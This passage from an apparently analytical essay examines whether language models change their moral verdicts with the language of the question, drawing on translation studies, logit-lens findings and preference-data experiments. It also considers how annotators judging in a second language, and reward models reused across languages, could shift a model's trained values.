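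Outright translation errors probably explain only a minority of individual verdict flips. In Skórski's sample of everyday moral conflicts from Reddit, 7 percent of the Polish translations had any detectable flaw, whereas changing the question language flipped about 18 percent of verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the languages and translators differ, and it leaves out subtle changes that a grader wouldn't count as flaws.

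Translation also can't be the main reason for the very low Hindi scores in Farid and colleagues' study. Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well in Hindi as in English on the same dilemmas, so the Hindi translation must have been good enough for a capable model to follow.

There is no way to tell whether translation causes the differences in MultiTP. Its translations may be good in most languages, but nobody has tested whether the verdicts change with a second translator or a round-trip translation, and machine translation is most likely to fail in its rarer languages. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses Google Translate to put ethical dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. It is suitably modest about the results, treating them as a test of whether a model's behavior carries over to another language, not of whether the dilemmas mean the same thing to people in another culture.

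## Do models show a counterpart of the human effect?

The third explanation is that a model has something like a first language and that its verdicts shift in other languages much as a person's do. Li and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare their models' leniency in Chinese with the way bilingual people judge in a non-native language, although they call the analogy imperfect.

This explanation claims that models accept more sacrifices outside their main language, especially in dilemmas like the footbridge, and that they do so for the same reason people do. The first claim could be true without the second. Suppose a developer trains a model in English not to recommend violence, and the training carries over poorly to Thai. The model might refuse to push the man when asked in English but agree to when asked in Thai. The results would look like those of the human experiments,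 but weaker emotion would not have caused them.

Some explanations of the human effect are easier to apply to models than others. A model has no childhood, but it could learn a rule mainly from English examples and apply it less reliably in other languages, which resembles the norm account. It can also understand a language poorly, which resembles the account based on processing effort. It is harder to say what would correspond to weaker emotion in a model.

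*From Monolingual to Bilingual* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize that a word has a pleasant or unpleasant meaning. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with English speakers' ratings for 99 percent of words in English, 87 percent in Chinese and 56 percent in Dutch, where its score was close to guessing. But the prompts told the model to be a native speaker who knew no other language, and the task was meant to imitate someone judging unfamiliar foreign words, so a model that played this part well should do badly. The test is also only loosely related to moral dilemmas, because recognizing that "problem" is an unpleasant word is very different from being reluctant to push someone off a bridge.

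### What is a model's first language?

A model's strongest language may not be the one in which it learned moral rules, and the model has no earliest language if developers mix languages in training.

One candidate for a model's native language is the language with the most training text. For Llama 2 this is clearly English, which made up 89 percent of its training data according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). It is less clear for Chinese models. One estimate suggests that 40 to 50 percent of Qwen2.5's text is in languages other than English, so English may still be its largest language.

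Another candidate is the language of preference training, which may matter more for moral verdicts than the amount of training text in each language. A model could be trained mostly on English text and then learn from Chinese-speaking raters what to recommend.

The remaining candidate is the language that the model's internal representations most resemble. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the output of a middle layer into a word as if it were the final output. This technique, known as the logit lens, often produces English words even when both the question and the answer are in another language.

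### Processing through English

*LinguaMap* (2026) describes several studies with this result, including work on Llama 2 by Wendler and colleagues. One interpretation is that the model converts the input into English, works out the answer and converts it back. Llama models, for example, seem to go through English when they translate from French into Chinese, which makes the translation worse.

The intermediate language doesn't have to be English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites a finding that two models trained heavily on Japanese, one of them adapted from Llama 2, default to Japanese. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites a different result for adapted models: their predictions stay in the original model's main language until the last layers. The paper concludes from this and related work that the intermediate language depends on the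 mix of training data. If so, a model trained mainly on Chinese should use Chinese as its intermediate language.

Finding English words in the middle layers also doesn't prove that the model is working in English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) discusses the alternative that models build representations that belong to no particular language and turn them into words only in the late layers. The nearest word to such a representation might often be English because the model was trained on so much English. Researchers have found language-neutral concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

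The preference for English is easier to test when it shows in a model's actions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on tasks in several languages. The agents often translated a task into English and planned in English. When the researchers removed the translation tool and compared runs of similar length, the agents behaved less consistently across languages, and the drop was larger in models that had relied more on English. Telling the agents to reason in the task's language had almost no effect, and they complied less than 1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues' models complied far more often when told to reason in Chinese, so compliance depends on the model and the task.

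If a model works through English, its verdicts should be more alike across languages, which is the opposite of a foreign-language effect. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues speculated that a model's verdicts in Hindi and Swahili might be either random or the same as its English verdicts, "as if English was the L1 of the LLM". In the second case, the model would translate the dilemma into English, reason about it and translate the answer back. As a possible sign of this, they noted that Llama 2 Chat answered Swahili and even Chinese prompts in English.

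A Spanish speaker who translated the footbridge dilemma from English into Spanish before judging it would presumably judge it much as if she had read it in Spanish. The human effect seems to require that people think in the foreign language, at least in part. So even if English is a model's first language, we can't predict a shift in its verdicts in Hindi without knowing how much of its processing it does in Hindi.

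### What the human findings predict

If models do have a counterpart of the human effect, the human experiments suggest what it should look like:

| Finding in people | Prediction for models |
|---|---|
| More people accept the sacrifice in a foreign language | More sacrificial choices outside the dominant language |
| The effect is larger for the footbridge than for the switch | The same difference |
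| The effect is probably larger in people who know the language less well | Larger changes in weaker languages |
| The effect depends on whether a language is foreign, not on which language it is | Models trained mainly on Chinese accept more sacrifices in English |

Guessing could produce some of the same results in models, as it could in people, so the switch dilemma is again a useful check. If a model reads both English and Chinese well, guessing would not make it accept more sacrifices in whichever language is foreign to it.

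### More sacrificial choices outside the dominant language?

The closest evidence on this prediction comes from the reasons models gave rather than their verdicts, and it goes against the prediction. In the explanations that Farid and colleagues scored, deontology ranked above utilitarianism only in Hindi. Hindi was the models' weakest language in much of the study, so a counterpart of the human effect should have led to fewer appeals to duty in Hindi than in the other languages.

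The Hindi result resembles one of the human findings, that people who struggle with a language seem less concerned about outcomes. The explanations in Hindi were also shorter and contained fewer words associated with moral concerns, as the processing account would predict. But the translated word list may miss more of these words in Hindi. The theory scores are also less reliable in Hindi. When an expert checked 20 explanations in each language, the average error was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English. A model can also write about duty and still choose to push the man.

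*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that earlier studies had given to 1,675 Iranians in Persian or a second language. The paper compares the people's answers across languages but reports only one set of answers for each model, so it can't show whether either model's verdicts change with the language.

In the footbridge dilemma, 37 percent of people reading in Persian and 35 percent of those reading in English said they would push the man, so there was no sign of the usual human effect for the models to match. Both models refused to push him. The human effect did appear in some other scenarios. In one about torturing a kidnapper to find missing children, 32.5 percent of people gave torture the lowest moral rating in Persian, compared with 23.5 percent in English. ChatGPT rated torture 1 out of 7, the lowest rating, and Claude rated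 it 2.

In another version of the trolley problem, participants could push the man, flip a switch or do nothing, and both models chose the switch. In the paper's results, people reading in Arabic, a second language, also preferred the switch, while Persian readers favored doing nothing. The paper nevertheless describes the models' choice as closer to those of first-language readers. Resembling either group doesn't show a foreign-language effect, because someone who would flip the switch in every language may agree with foreign-language readers even though her verdict doesn't depend on the language.

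### Footbridge, switch and the ceiling

On the switch dilemma, models have even less room than people to accept more sacrifices in another language. With two of Himmelreich's wordings, all four OpenAI models already accepted the sacrifice in 94 to 100 percent of runs. A rise on the footbridge in Hindi with no change on the switch would match the human pattern, but the switch result could be due solely to acceptance already being near 100 percent.

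The footbridge can have the opposite problem, since GPT-4o never agreed to push the man. Even if the true chance of a yes rose tenfold, from 0.1 percent in English to 1 percent in Hindi, there would be a better than one-in-three chance of getting no yes at all in 100 Hindi runs. A researcher who can see the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" could detect such a change. Otherwise, it is better to use dilemmas in which the model accepts the sacrifice about half the time.

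Newer models' answers to the footbridge dilemma may have more room to shift. *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) reports that answers to both trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian as ChatGPT became more capable. When Himmelreich repeated the study, the difference on the switch came mostly from refusals, but part of the difference on the footbridge remained. When the prompt described the case in full, the reasoning model o3 agreed to push in 43 percent of runs, and o3-mini did so even more often. But o3's figure fell to 9 percent when the prompt asked whether pushing was permissible, so even this result depends on the wording.

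If better reasoning does make models more willing to push, a model that reasons less well in Swahili might answer more like an older model and refuse, which would be the opposite of the human effect. This is speculation, since both studies of the OpenAI models compared models but not languages. Still, the possibility makes a fall in sacrificial choices outside English as interesting as a rise.

### Larger changes in weaker languages?

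In MultiTP, the test with self-driving cars, Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a language's number of speakers and how far models' answers were from people's. The test isn't suited to checking the prediction of larger changes in weaker languages, because the number of speakers is a poor measure of training text and the score doesn't show whether a model became more willing to sacrifice anyone.

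The scenarios also lack the conflict that matters in the footbridge dilemma, because the prompt lists the two groups as equal options, neither of which is presented as intervening. If a foreign language mainly weakens people's aversion to causing harm, it should make little difference to choices like these. MultiTP might therefore show no effect of weaker languages even if models had an exact counterpart of the human effect.

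Khandelwal and colleagues' older results offer a little evidence against the prediction. GPT-4's and Llama 2 Chat's verdicts differed most from their English ones in Russian, a language with plenty of training text, and not in Hindi or Swahili. But ChatGPT's Russian verdicts were quite similar to its English ones. The study used only nine dilemmas, none of them a trolley case, so the evidence is weak either way.

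Poor ability in a language affected the reasons ChatGPT chose. Its average score for principled reasoning was 48 in English, 45 in Chinese and 26 in Hindi, and the Hindi score was no better than random choice would produce. A researcher looking for larger effects in a model's weaker languages would first need to rule out this kind of failure.

### Models trained mainly on Chinese

The most informative prediction is the last one, because it separates "foreign" from "Chinese", as Costa and colleagues' second experiment separated "foreign" from "Spanish". No study has tested it with sacrificial dilemmas, but Li and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether leniency behaves in this way. Five of their 13 models come from Chinese developers: Ernie, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Averaging the rates they list for each model gives the following percentages of harsh verdicts:

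| Stories and models | Everything in English | Everything in Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories, five Chinese models | 40.1 | 28.4 | −11.7 |
| Reddit stories, eight other models | 39.2 | 37.0 | −2.2 |
| Chinese stories, five Chinese models | 34.6 | 27.5 | −7.1 |
| Chinese stories, eight other models | 31.4 | 29.8 | −1.6 |

The Chinese models are more lenient in Chinese than in English, and by a larger margin than the other models. The only exception among the five is GLM on the Reddit stories, where its rate of harsh verdicts rose from 35.3 percent in English to 40.9 percent in Chinese. If models became more lenient in a foreign language, the Chinese models would be more lenient in English.

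On the Reddit stories, both Chinese and non-Chinese models are more lenient in Chinese, whether or not it counts as their foreign language. If English is foreign to the five Chinese models and Chinese is foreign to the other eight, the Chinese models are 11.7 points less lenient in their foreign language, while the others are 2.2 points more lenient in theirs. The average of the two groups is about 5 points less lenient in a foreign language, but about 7 points more lenient in Chinese.

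English may be the dominant language of the Chinese models too, which would make Chinese foreign to all 13. Even then, the Chinese models should have shifted less than the others, because they presumably had more training in Chinese, but they shifted more. This comparison is limited because five models are a small group, and their developers may have trained them differently in ways unrelated to the amount of Chinese text. Ernie's large shift also raises the average, although the other four still became 8.7 points more lenient on the Reddit stories. Li and colleagues note that, with only two languages, they can't tell whether Chinese is special or whether any language other than English would have this effect.

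For a conference poster, *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov tested a Russian model, YaGPT, on trolley dilemmas in Russian. YaGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.67 with human data, compared with 0.18 for Microsoft's Phi-3.1 in English. They attribute the difference to the language of the training text. But these are different models, each tested in what is probably its strongest language, so the comparison doesn't show how a model's answers change in a weaker one.

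### Leniency is not acceptance of sacrifice

Even if leniency had followed the predicted pattern, it would not have been the human effect. The models in Li and colleagues' study judged whether someone had behaved badly in an everyday conflict, usually one where nobody had to be harmed to save others. Accepting a sacrifice means deciding that saving several people justifies harming one. A model can judge everyday behavior more leniently without giving more weight to the number of people saved.

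A lenient verdict can even come from giving more weight to a rule. In one of Li and colleagues' Chinese stories, the administrator of an online forum deletes every thread about a controversial public figure to prevent arguments. In English, a model condemned this as censorship. In Chinese, it excused the administrator, who "intended to maintain platform order". This lenient verdict is based on order and authority, with no sign of a weaker aversion to harm.

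Leniency has a better human parallel, since people also condemn everyday offenses such as queue-jumping less harshly in a foreign language. To tell leniency from acceptance of sacrifice, a researcher could give a model two versions of the footbridge story, one in which a bystander pushes the man and one in which she refuses. Suppose the model, in English, approves of the push 30 percent of the time and the refusal 80 percent of the time. If the figures in Hindi were 40 and 90 percent, the model would simply be more lenient in Hindi, but if they were 40 and 70 percent, it would be more in favor of sacrifice.

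### An experiment that could decide the matter

A good test would copy the crossed design of Costa and colleagues' second experiment. Researchers would train two versions of the same model, one mainly on English and one mainly on Chinese, with the proportions reversed. They would then give both versions footbridge-like and switch-like dilemmas in both languages. These invented results for the footbridge-like dilemmas would support a counterpart of the human effect:

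| Main training language | Accepts in English | Accepts in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 42% |
| Chinese | 40% | 30% |

Acceptance is 11 points higher on average in the foreign language, but only 1 point higher in Chinese than in English. The rise should be smaller for switch-like dilemmas. Testing this would require switch-like dilemmas that the models accept only some of the time, because acceptance that is already near 100% has little room to rise.

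A test for this effect in models should include equal numbers of dilemmas first written in each language, with several wordings of each dilemma, so that translation errors don't all favor the same result. The models should also answer factual questions about each story, such as how many people would die, to check that they understood it. Refusals should be counted separately. Adding languages that the models understand less well but can still read would show whether the effect grows as comprehension declines.

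This would establish a similarity in behavior. To investigate the cause, the researchers could make four models by giving each original model preference training in either English or Chinese. If acceptance rose when the question was not in the language of preference training, regardless of the main language of the pretraining text, the likely cause would be learned rules that transfer poorly between languages. The researchers could use the logit lens to check whether the models worked in the question's language or converted the question into another language. Adding versions of the dilemmas in which the harm saves nobody would allow process dissociation, which is used in human studies to separate aversion to harm from concern for outcomes. The closest match to the human findings would be a weaker aversion to harm with little change in concern for outcomes.

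Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, or even a simpler version with existing Chinese and Western models. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured models' answers to utilitarian dilemmas but used only English, and it recommends translating the dilemmas. Training new models would be expensive, but testing existing ones would not be. Himmelreich notes that 100 runs of each wording cost very little. Results from existing models would be harder to interpret, because developers rarely disclose how much of each language they trained on or which languages their raters spoke.

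## Feedback from people judging in a second language

Even if models have no foreign-language effect of their own, they could learn one from the people who train them. Suppose a developer hires a woman in Beijing as an annotator, to compare two English answers to the footbridge dilemma, one in favor of pushing the man and one against. She would prefer the answer against pushing if she read them in Chinese, but in English she prefers the one in favor, and the developer records only her English choice. If enough annotators' preferences shift in the same way, the finished model may recommend pushing to everyone, including people who ask in their first language.

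### Who compares the answers

OpenAI described its annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. At least 96 percent of the training text was in English. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The published results cover nationality, ethnicity, gender, age and education but not first language. Most Bangladeshis grow up speaking Bengali, while some Filipinos grow up with English alongside another language, so nationality gives only a rough idea of how many contractors were working in a foreign language.

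The clearest case is the *BeaverTails* (2023) dataset of judgments about how harmful and how helpful a chatbot's answers are. A data company assembled 70 annotators, all of whom had passed the College English Test, an exam for Chinese university students. The paper compares their pay with the minimum wage in Beijing and acknowledges that they had similar cultural backgrounds. It doesn't give their first languages, but the text they judged was in English, which was probably a foreign language for nearly all of them.

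In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the answers, and asked them about their English. About 99 percent of the resulting text is in English. Of the participants, 59.1 percent called themselves native speakers, 27.0 percent fluent, 10.7 percent advanced and 3.3 percent intermediate or basic, so about two in five were using a foreign language. The share was probably much lower in some older datasets. Kirk and colleagues report that the surveyed annotators for one early Anthropic dataset all lived in the United States, and those for DeepMind's Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom.

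The share can also vary within a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. About 89 percent of those who judged general requests lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Only 36 percent of those who judged programming did, while 20 percent lived in India and 15 percent in Egypt. A third group judged answers in 13 other languages and had to be fluent in the language they judged. But annotators were asked to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, apparently even when the answers were in Korean or Polish. Some of them may therefore have read the answers in their first language and worked out their reasons in a foreign one.

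One way to avoid the problem is to let more people judge in their own language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India, with 66 percent of the comparisons in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi. Some annotators may still have judged in a second language, since Hindi and English would both be later-learned languages for an Indian annotator whose first language is Tamil.

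Researchers can easily record annotators' languages. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of disagreement about whether one statement follows from another, lists its 21 annotators' first languages, the ages at which they learned English, and how they rated their own reading and writing. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports crowdworkers' primary and fluent languages. For *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset of moral stories, the researchers asked annotators for their native language and a certificate in their first foreign language. Developers of commercial models rarely publish anything comparable, although Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for this kind of work in 2025.

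### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually turn annotators' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of preferring A, so the difference in reward equals the log odds. The difference is 0 if people split evenly and about 1 if 73 percent prefer A.

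During training, the reward model adjusts its scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share P of them chose A and d is the difference in reward, the training minimizes

−P × ln σ(d) − (1 − P) × ln[1 − σ(d)]

where σ(d) is the probability in the first formula. The minimum is at σ(d) = P, so the model does best when its predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose A. The formula makes no allowance for the language they were reading.

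Now let A be an answer that recommends a sacrifice and B one that refuses it. Suppose 45 percent of annotators prefer A when they read in their first language and 58 percent do in a foreign one. If 60 percent of the annotators are working in a foreign language, the share for the whole pool is

0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 58% = 52.8%

The mixed pool reverses the majority, so the sacrificial answer now scores higher. The difference in reward is ln(0.528 / 0.472), or +0.11, whereas it would be ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20, if everyone worked in their first language.

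The human experiments lead us to expect an effect of about 13 points for dilemmas like the footbridge, but other figures are plausible too. In the meta-analysis of 91 experiments, a foreign language multiplied the odds by 1.34, which would raise 45 percent only to 52.3. The second row of the table uses this smaller effect, and the third uses the rates from Costa and colleagues' first experiment, where few people accepted the sacrifice in either language.

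| Prefer the sacrifice, first language | Prefer it, foreign language | Mixed pool | Reward difference, all in first language | Reward difference, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 52.8% | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| 45% | 52.3% | 49.4% | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 33% | 27.8% | −1.39 | −0.95 |

The majority changes only in the first row. With this mix of annotators and a starting point of 45 percent, the effect has to exceed about 8.3 points to change it. The reward difference changes most in the third row, by 0.43, but the refusal still scores much higher there.

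A flip matters because the next stage of training can exaggerate small differences in reward. Developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty and there are only two possible answers, the best balance between reward and penalty is

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

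OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If a model started out giving each answer half the time, a difference of −0.20 would reduce the sacrificial answer to almost 0 percent, and +0.11 would raise it above 99 percent. With the smaller effect in the second row, the model would still recommend the sacrifice about a quarter of the time. In the third row, it would almost never do so, whichever language the annotators used. Real training stops before reaching these theoretical limits, and InstructGPT's also included a term to preserve the model's general abilities. A reward model is also rarely trained on enough judgments of one dilemma to learn the exact split, so it has to generalize from similar cases.

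### Would annotators show the effect?

No one seems to have directly tested whether annotators prefer different answers when they work in a foreign language. In most of the human experiments, participants decide what they would do, whereas an annotator judges what someone else has written. The closest evidence is probably the Tanzanian experiment by Białek and colleagues, in which people also judged someone else's sacrifice more favorably in a foreign language. But rating one man's character is different from choosing between two pieces of advice.

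Annotators may also be too good at English to show much of an effect. Of the PRISM participants who weren't native speakers, 92 percent rated their English as fluent or advanced. The annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* rated their English reading at 5.71 out of 6 on average. Khandelwal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Čavar and Tytus, in which people who knew a foreign language better and were more at home in its culture made fewer sacrificial choices in it. The same could be true of a contractor who has worked in English for ten years.

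However, starting to learn a language early does not always prevent the effect. The annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* had begun learning English at age 7.7 on average, about the same age as the Spanish speakers in Costa and colleagues' second experiment, who still showed a large effect. High proficiency did not always remove the effect in the human experiments either.

Annotators also rarely see dilemmas of this kind, which is another reason for doubt. In the data for InstructGPT's reward model, contractors marked 1.1 percent of the training prompts as requests for a moral judgment. If that rate held for all 33,207 prompts, there were about 365 such requests, and presumably few of them involved sacrificing anyone. Wang and colleagues removed requests involving harmful or illegal content, as well as cases where annotators strongly disagreed. Filtering out disagreement is most likely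 to discard the dilemmas that divide people almost evenly, where verdicts are most likely to flip.

Other datasets involve more moral judgment. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold two-thirds of their conversations about their values or about controversial subjects. In *BeaverTails*, annotators ranked answers by safety, including answers to questions about theft, violence and cheating. Since people condemn everyday offenses less harshly in a foreign language, annotators working in one might also be more tolerant of an answer that helps someone cheat. This is a guess, but such tolerance would affect far more training data than the footbridge dilemma does.

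Written rules could limit any such tolerance. The *BeaverTails* annotators had a long guide to 14 kinds of harm. The researchers accepted a batch of annotations only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of a sample, and they rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Annotators who have learned to apply such a guide have less reason to consult their own feelings about a case. Kirk and colleagues gave their participants no rules about what makes an answer good, so individual reactions probably had more influence on the judgments in PRISM.

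Culture is the hardest complication to remove from existing data. Kumar and Jurgens found that the ethical preferences behind people's choices were correlated with their first language, even though each group judged the dilemmas in that language. If the *BeaverTails* annotators were more tolerant of a certain answer than Americans, it could be because they were reading English as a foreign language, or they might judge the answer the same way in Chinese. Comparing the native and non-native speakers in PRISM would have the same problem, and those participants also chose their own topics, so they rated different answers.

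### A cheap experiment

Random assignment would solve most of this. A researcher could recruit bilingual annotators from the platforms that developers already use, half with Spanish as their first language and English as a foreign one, and half the reverse, then randomly assign each person to work in one of the two languages. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers, with the order of the answers varied. Including both groups separates the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of using English, as it did for Costa and colleagues.

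Some pairs should concern sacrificial dilemmas that split people nearly evenly in a pilot study, because judgments about those are most likely to flip. Others could cover everyday offenses and requests for harmful help, which are more common in real training data. A few should have a clearly correct answer, to check that people understand what they read. As in the proposed test for models, half of the material should be originally written in one language and half in the other. The annotators should take a short language test and report when and where they learned their second language.

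If each person judged one dilemma, a study would need about 460 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 58 percent, and about 1,460 for the same chance of detecting a smaller rise to 52.3 percent. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, so at ten minutes per person the two studies would cost roughly £700 and £2,200, plus the platform's fees. Asking each person to judge several dilemmas would provide more information for the money, although a long series might hide the effect.

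The researcher could also give half the annotators a detailed rulebook to see whether it shrinks the gap between languages. With a larger set of judgments, the researcher could train one reward model on the first-language choices and another on the foreign-language choices, then compare their scores for new dilemmas. A difference in annotators' choices might not appear in these scores if the reward models learned mostly from other kinds of requests.

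## Feedback reused across languages

Developers often use judgments of English answers to train a model that also answers in Hindi or Polish, because human judgments are expensive and most existing ones are in English. They can translate the preference data, or train a reward model on the English data and use it to score answers in other languages. Having speakers of each language judge answers in that language costs more.

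Suppose a woman asks whether she should report her brother for tax fraud. Answer A tells her to report him, and answer B tells her to stay out of it. Suppose also that 60 percent of English-speaking annotators prefer A, but only 40 percent of Hindi-speaking annotators do.

### What each method does to a difference

Translating the data applies the English majority's preference to Hindi. The Hindi version of A keeps the label "better", and the difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or +0.41, in both languages. Hindi speakers' own choices would have given −0.41, so translation removes the difference between the two groups.

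Translation can also create a difference, though occasional errors are unlikely to. If one translation in ten reversed the advice by dropping a "not", support for reporting the brother would fall only from 60 percent to 58. The majority would change only if more than half of the translations had this error. A consistent change of tone is riskier. If the program always turns "you should report him" into something closer to "you must", the model learns to give blunt orders in Hindi that no annotator chose.

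The assumption behind this method appears as a formula in *MuRating* (2025), which in the notation used here is

P(A preferred to B in Hindi) ≈ P(A preferred to B in English)

That paper is about selecting good web pages for training, where the assumption is plausible. We can't make the same assumption for the question about the brother, because we want to find out whether it holds there.

Using a reward model trained in English to score answers in other languages relies on a similar assumption. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) starts from the idea that a good English answer is still good in Spanish. Suppose, though, that English speakers prefer answer A to a dilemma and Hindi speakers prefer B. If the reward model works well in Hindi, it will probably score A higher there too, and the difference between the two groups disappears. If it works poorly in Hindi, its scores may depend on length or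 formality instead, which can create a difference between the languages that reflects neither group's views. A test that uses translated English labels can hide the problem, because it counts A as the correct answer in Hindi and would penalize a reward model that scored B higher.

Native judgments can preserve the 60–40 split and its reverse. They can also create a false difference if the English-speaking annotators are retirees and the Hindi-speaking ones are students, if the two groups follow different rules, or if one group is working in a second language. They hide a real difference if both candidate answers say the woman should report her brother.

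### Early results on general helpfulness

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,870 comparisons from an English test, RewardBench, into 23 languages. Each comparison has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets a point for scoring the better answer higher. Ordinary language models used as judges did about 3 percent worse on average than in English. Two other kinds of reward model, both trained on preference data, did more than 8 percent worse. Using Google Translate instead of a weaker translation system raised scores by 1 to 3 percent.

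Most of the test covers chat, mathematics and programming, but its safety questions come closer to moral judgment. When native speakers judged a sample from the whole test, they disagreed with the English label on 16 percent of the items in Hindi, 13 percent in Indonesian and 20 percent in Spanish. Gureja and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to annotators' mistakes, such as choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Agreement rose to 94 to 98 percent after they filtered the items, talked to the annotators and updated labels.

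Some annotators may have misunderstood the task. But one of the disputed Indonesian items is a question about how to prepare valerian or kava at home for anxiety, and annotators had to choose between a refusal and general guidance. Someone who prefers the guidance may think that refusing is overcautious. Treating that preference as a mistake would remove the kind of difference that a multilingual test of moral judgment should find.

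Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested the effect on a finished model. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One came from a model that answered in English and was then machine-translated, and the other came from a model that answered directly in the target language. A single reward model ranked the two. The model trained on English preferences alone beat the original in 46.4 percent of comparisons across the 23 languages, and the rest were ties or losses. Training on all the languages raised the win rate to as much as 53.4 percent.

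This is good evidence that multilingual preference data make a model more helpful, but it is little evidence about values. No speakers of the 23 languages made the choices, and the main test set avoided culturally specific questions. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 percent of the time, so the model mostly learned not to sound like a translation.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language by 3 to 4 percent on a multilingual version of RewardBench. This is encouraging for questions with a clearly better answer. But where speakers of different languages disagree, a test based on English labels favors a reward model trained on English choices.

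### The same order but different scores

A reward model can rank two answers the same way in every language and still give both higher scores in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four language models the same requests and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian the lowest. The language models rated answers from 1 to 5, with a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. The reward models tended to give lower scores in languages with a larger share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

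One reward model ranked the better answer higher in 93 percent of the English comparisons and 87 percent of the Ukrainian ones. But with the same passing score for both languages, 23 percent of the English answers passed, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, where the score was high enough to pass, although the better answer scored higher in both languages.

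This generosity need not change a moral verdict. If the reward model adds the same amount, *c*, to every Hindi score, then

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

and training that compares two Hindi answers to the same question will favor the same one as in English. The extra points matter when a developer discards answers below a fixed score, since harmful advice could then pass more easily in Hindi. They also matter if answers in different languages compete, because a model could earn a higher reward just by switching language.

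*CroCo* (2026) avoids both problems by using an English-trained reward model only to rank answers within each language. Its reward model gave similar average scores across languages, so the bias doesn't affect every reward model equally. Translation may also explain some of what Zhou and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations in M-RewardBench as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues produced them with Google Translate and then had people check the results.

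Other evidence suggests that the judgments themselves vary. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how well a model's judgments of the same content agreed across languages, treating each language as a separate judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the average as a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

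That may be less serious than it sounds, because the answers under judgment were all correct, and kappa can be low when nearly every judgment should be the same. If a judge approves 90 percent of answers in each of two languages and its judgments match on 87 percent of them, chance would produce 82 percent agreement. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.28.

### Native judgments about norms and values

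None of these results shows how well a reward model handles questions on which cultures differ. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test in ten languages in which a reward model must pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four. The questions cover everyday knowledge, language, safety and values, and those on values were the hardest.

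A reward model's score on M-RewardBench is a poor guide to its score on CARB. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the tests, two reward models scored 79.9 and 80.4 percent on M-RewardBench but 40.9 and 63.6 percent on CARB. When Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well the trained model did on cultural tasks, whereas CARB scores explained more than 60 percent. But CARB only partly measures what people in each culture prefer, because language models wrote the "correct" answers from cultural reference material and people checked only a sample.

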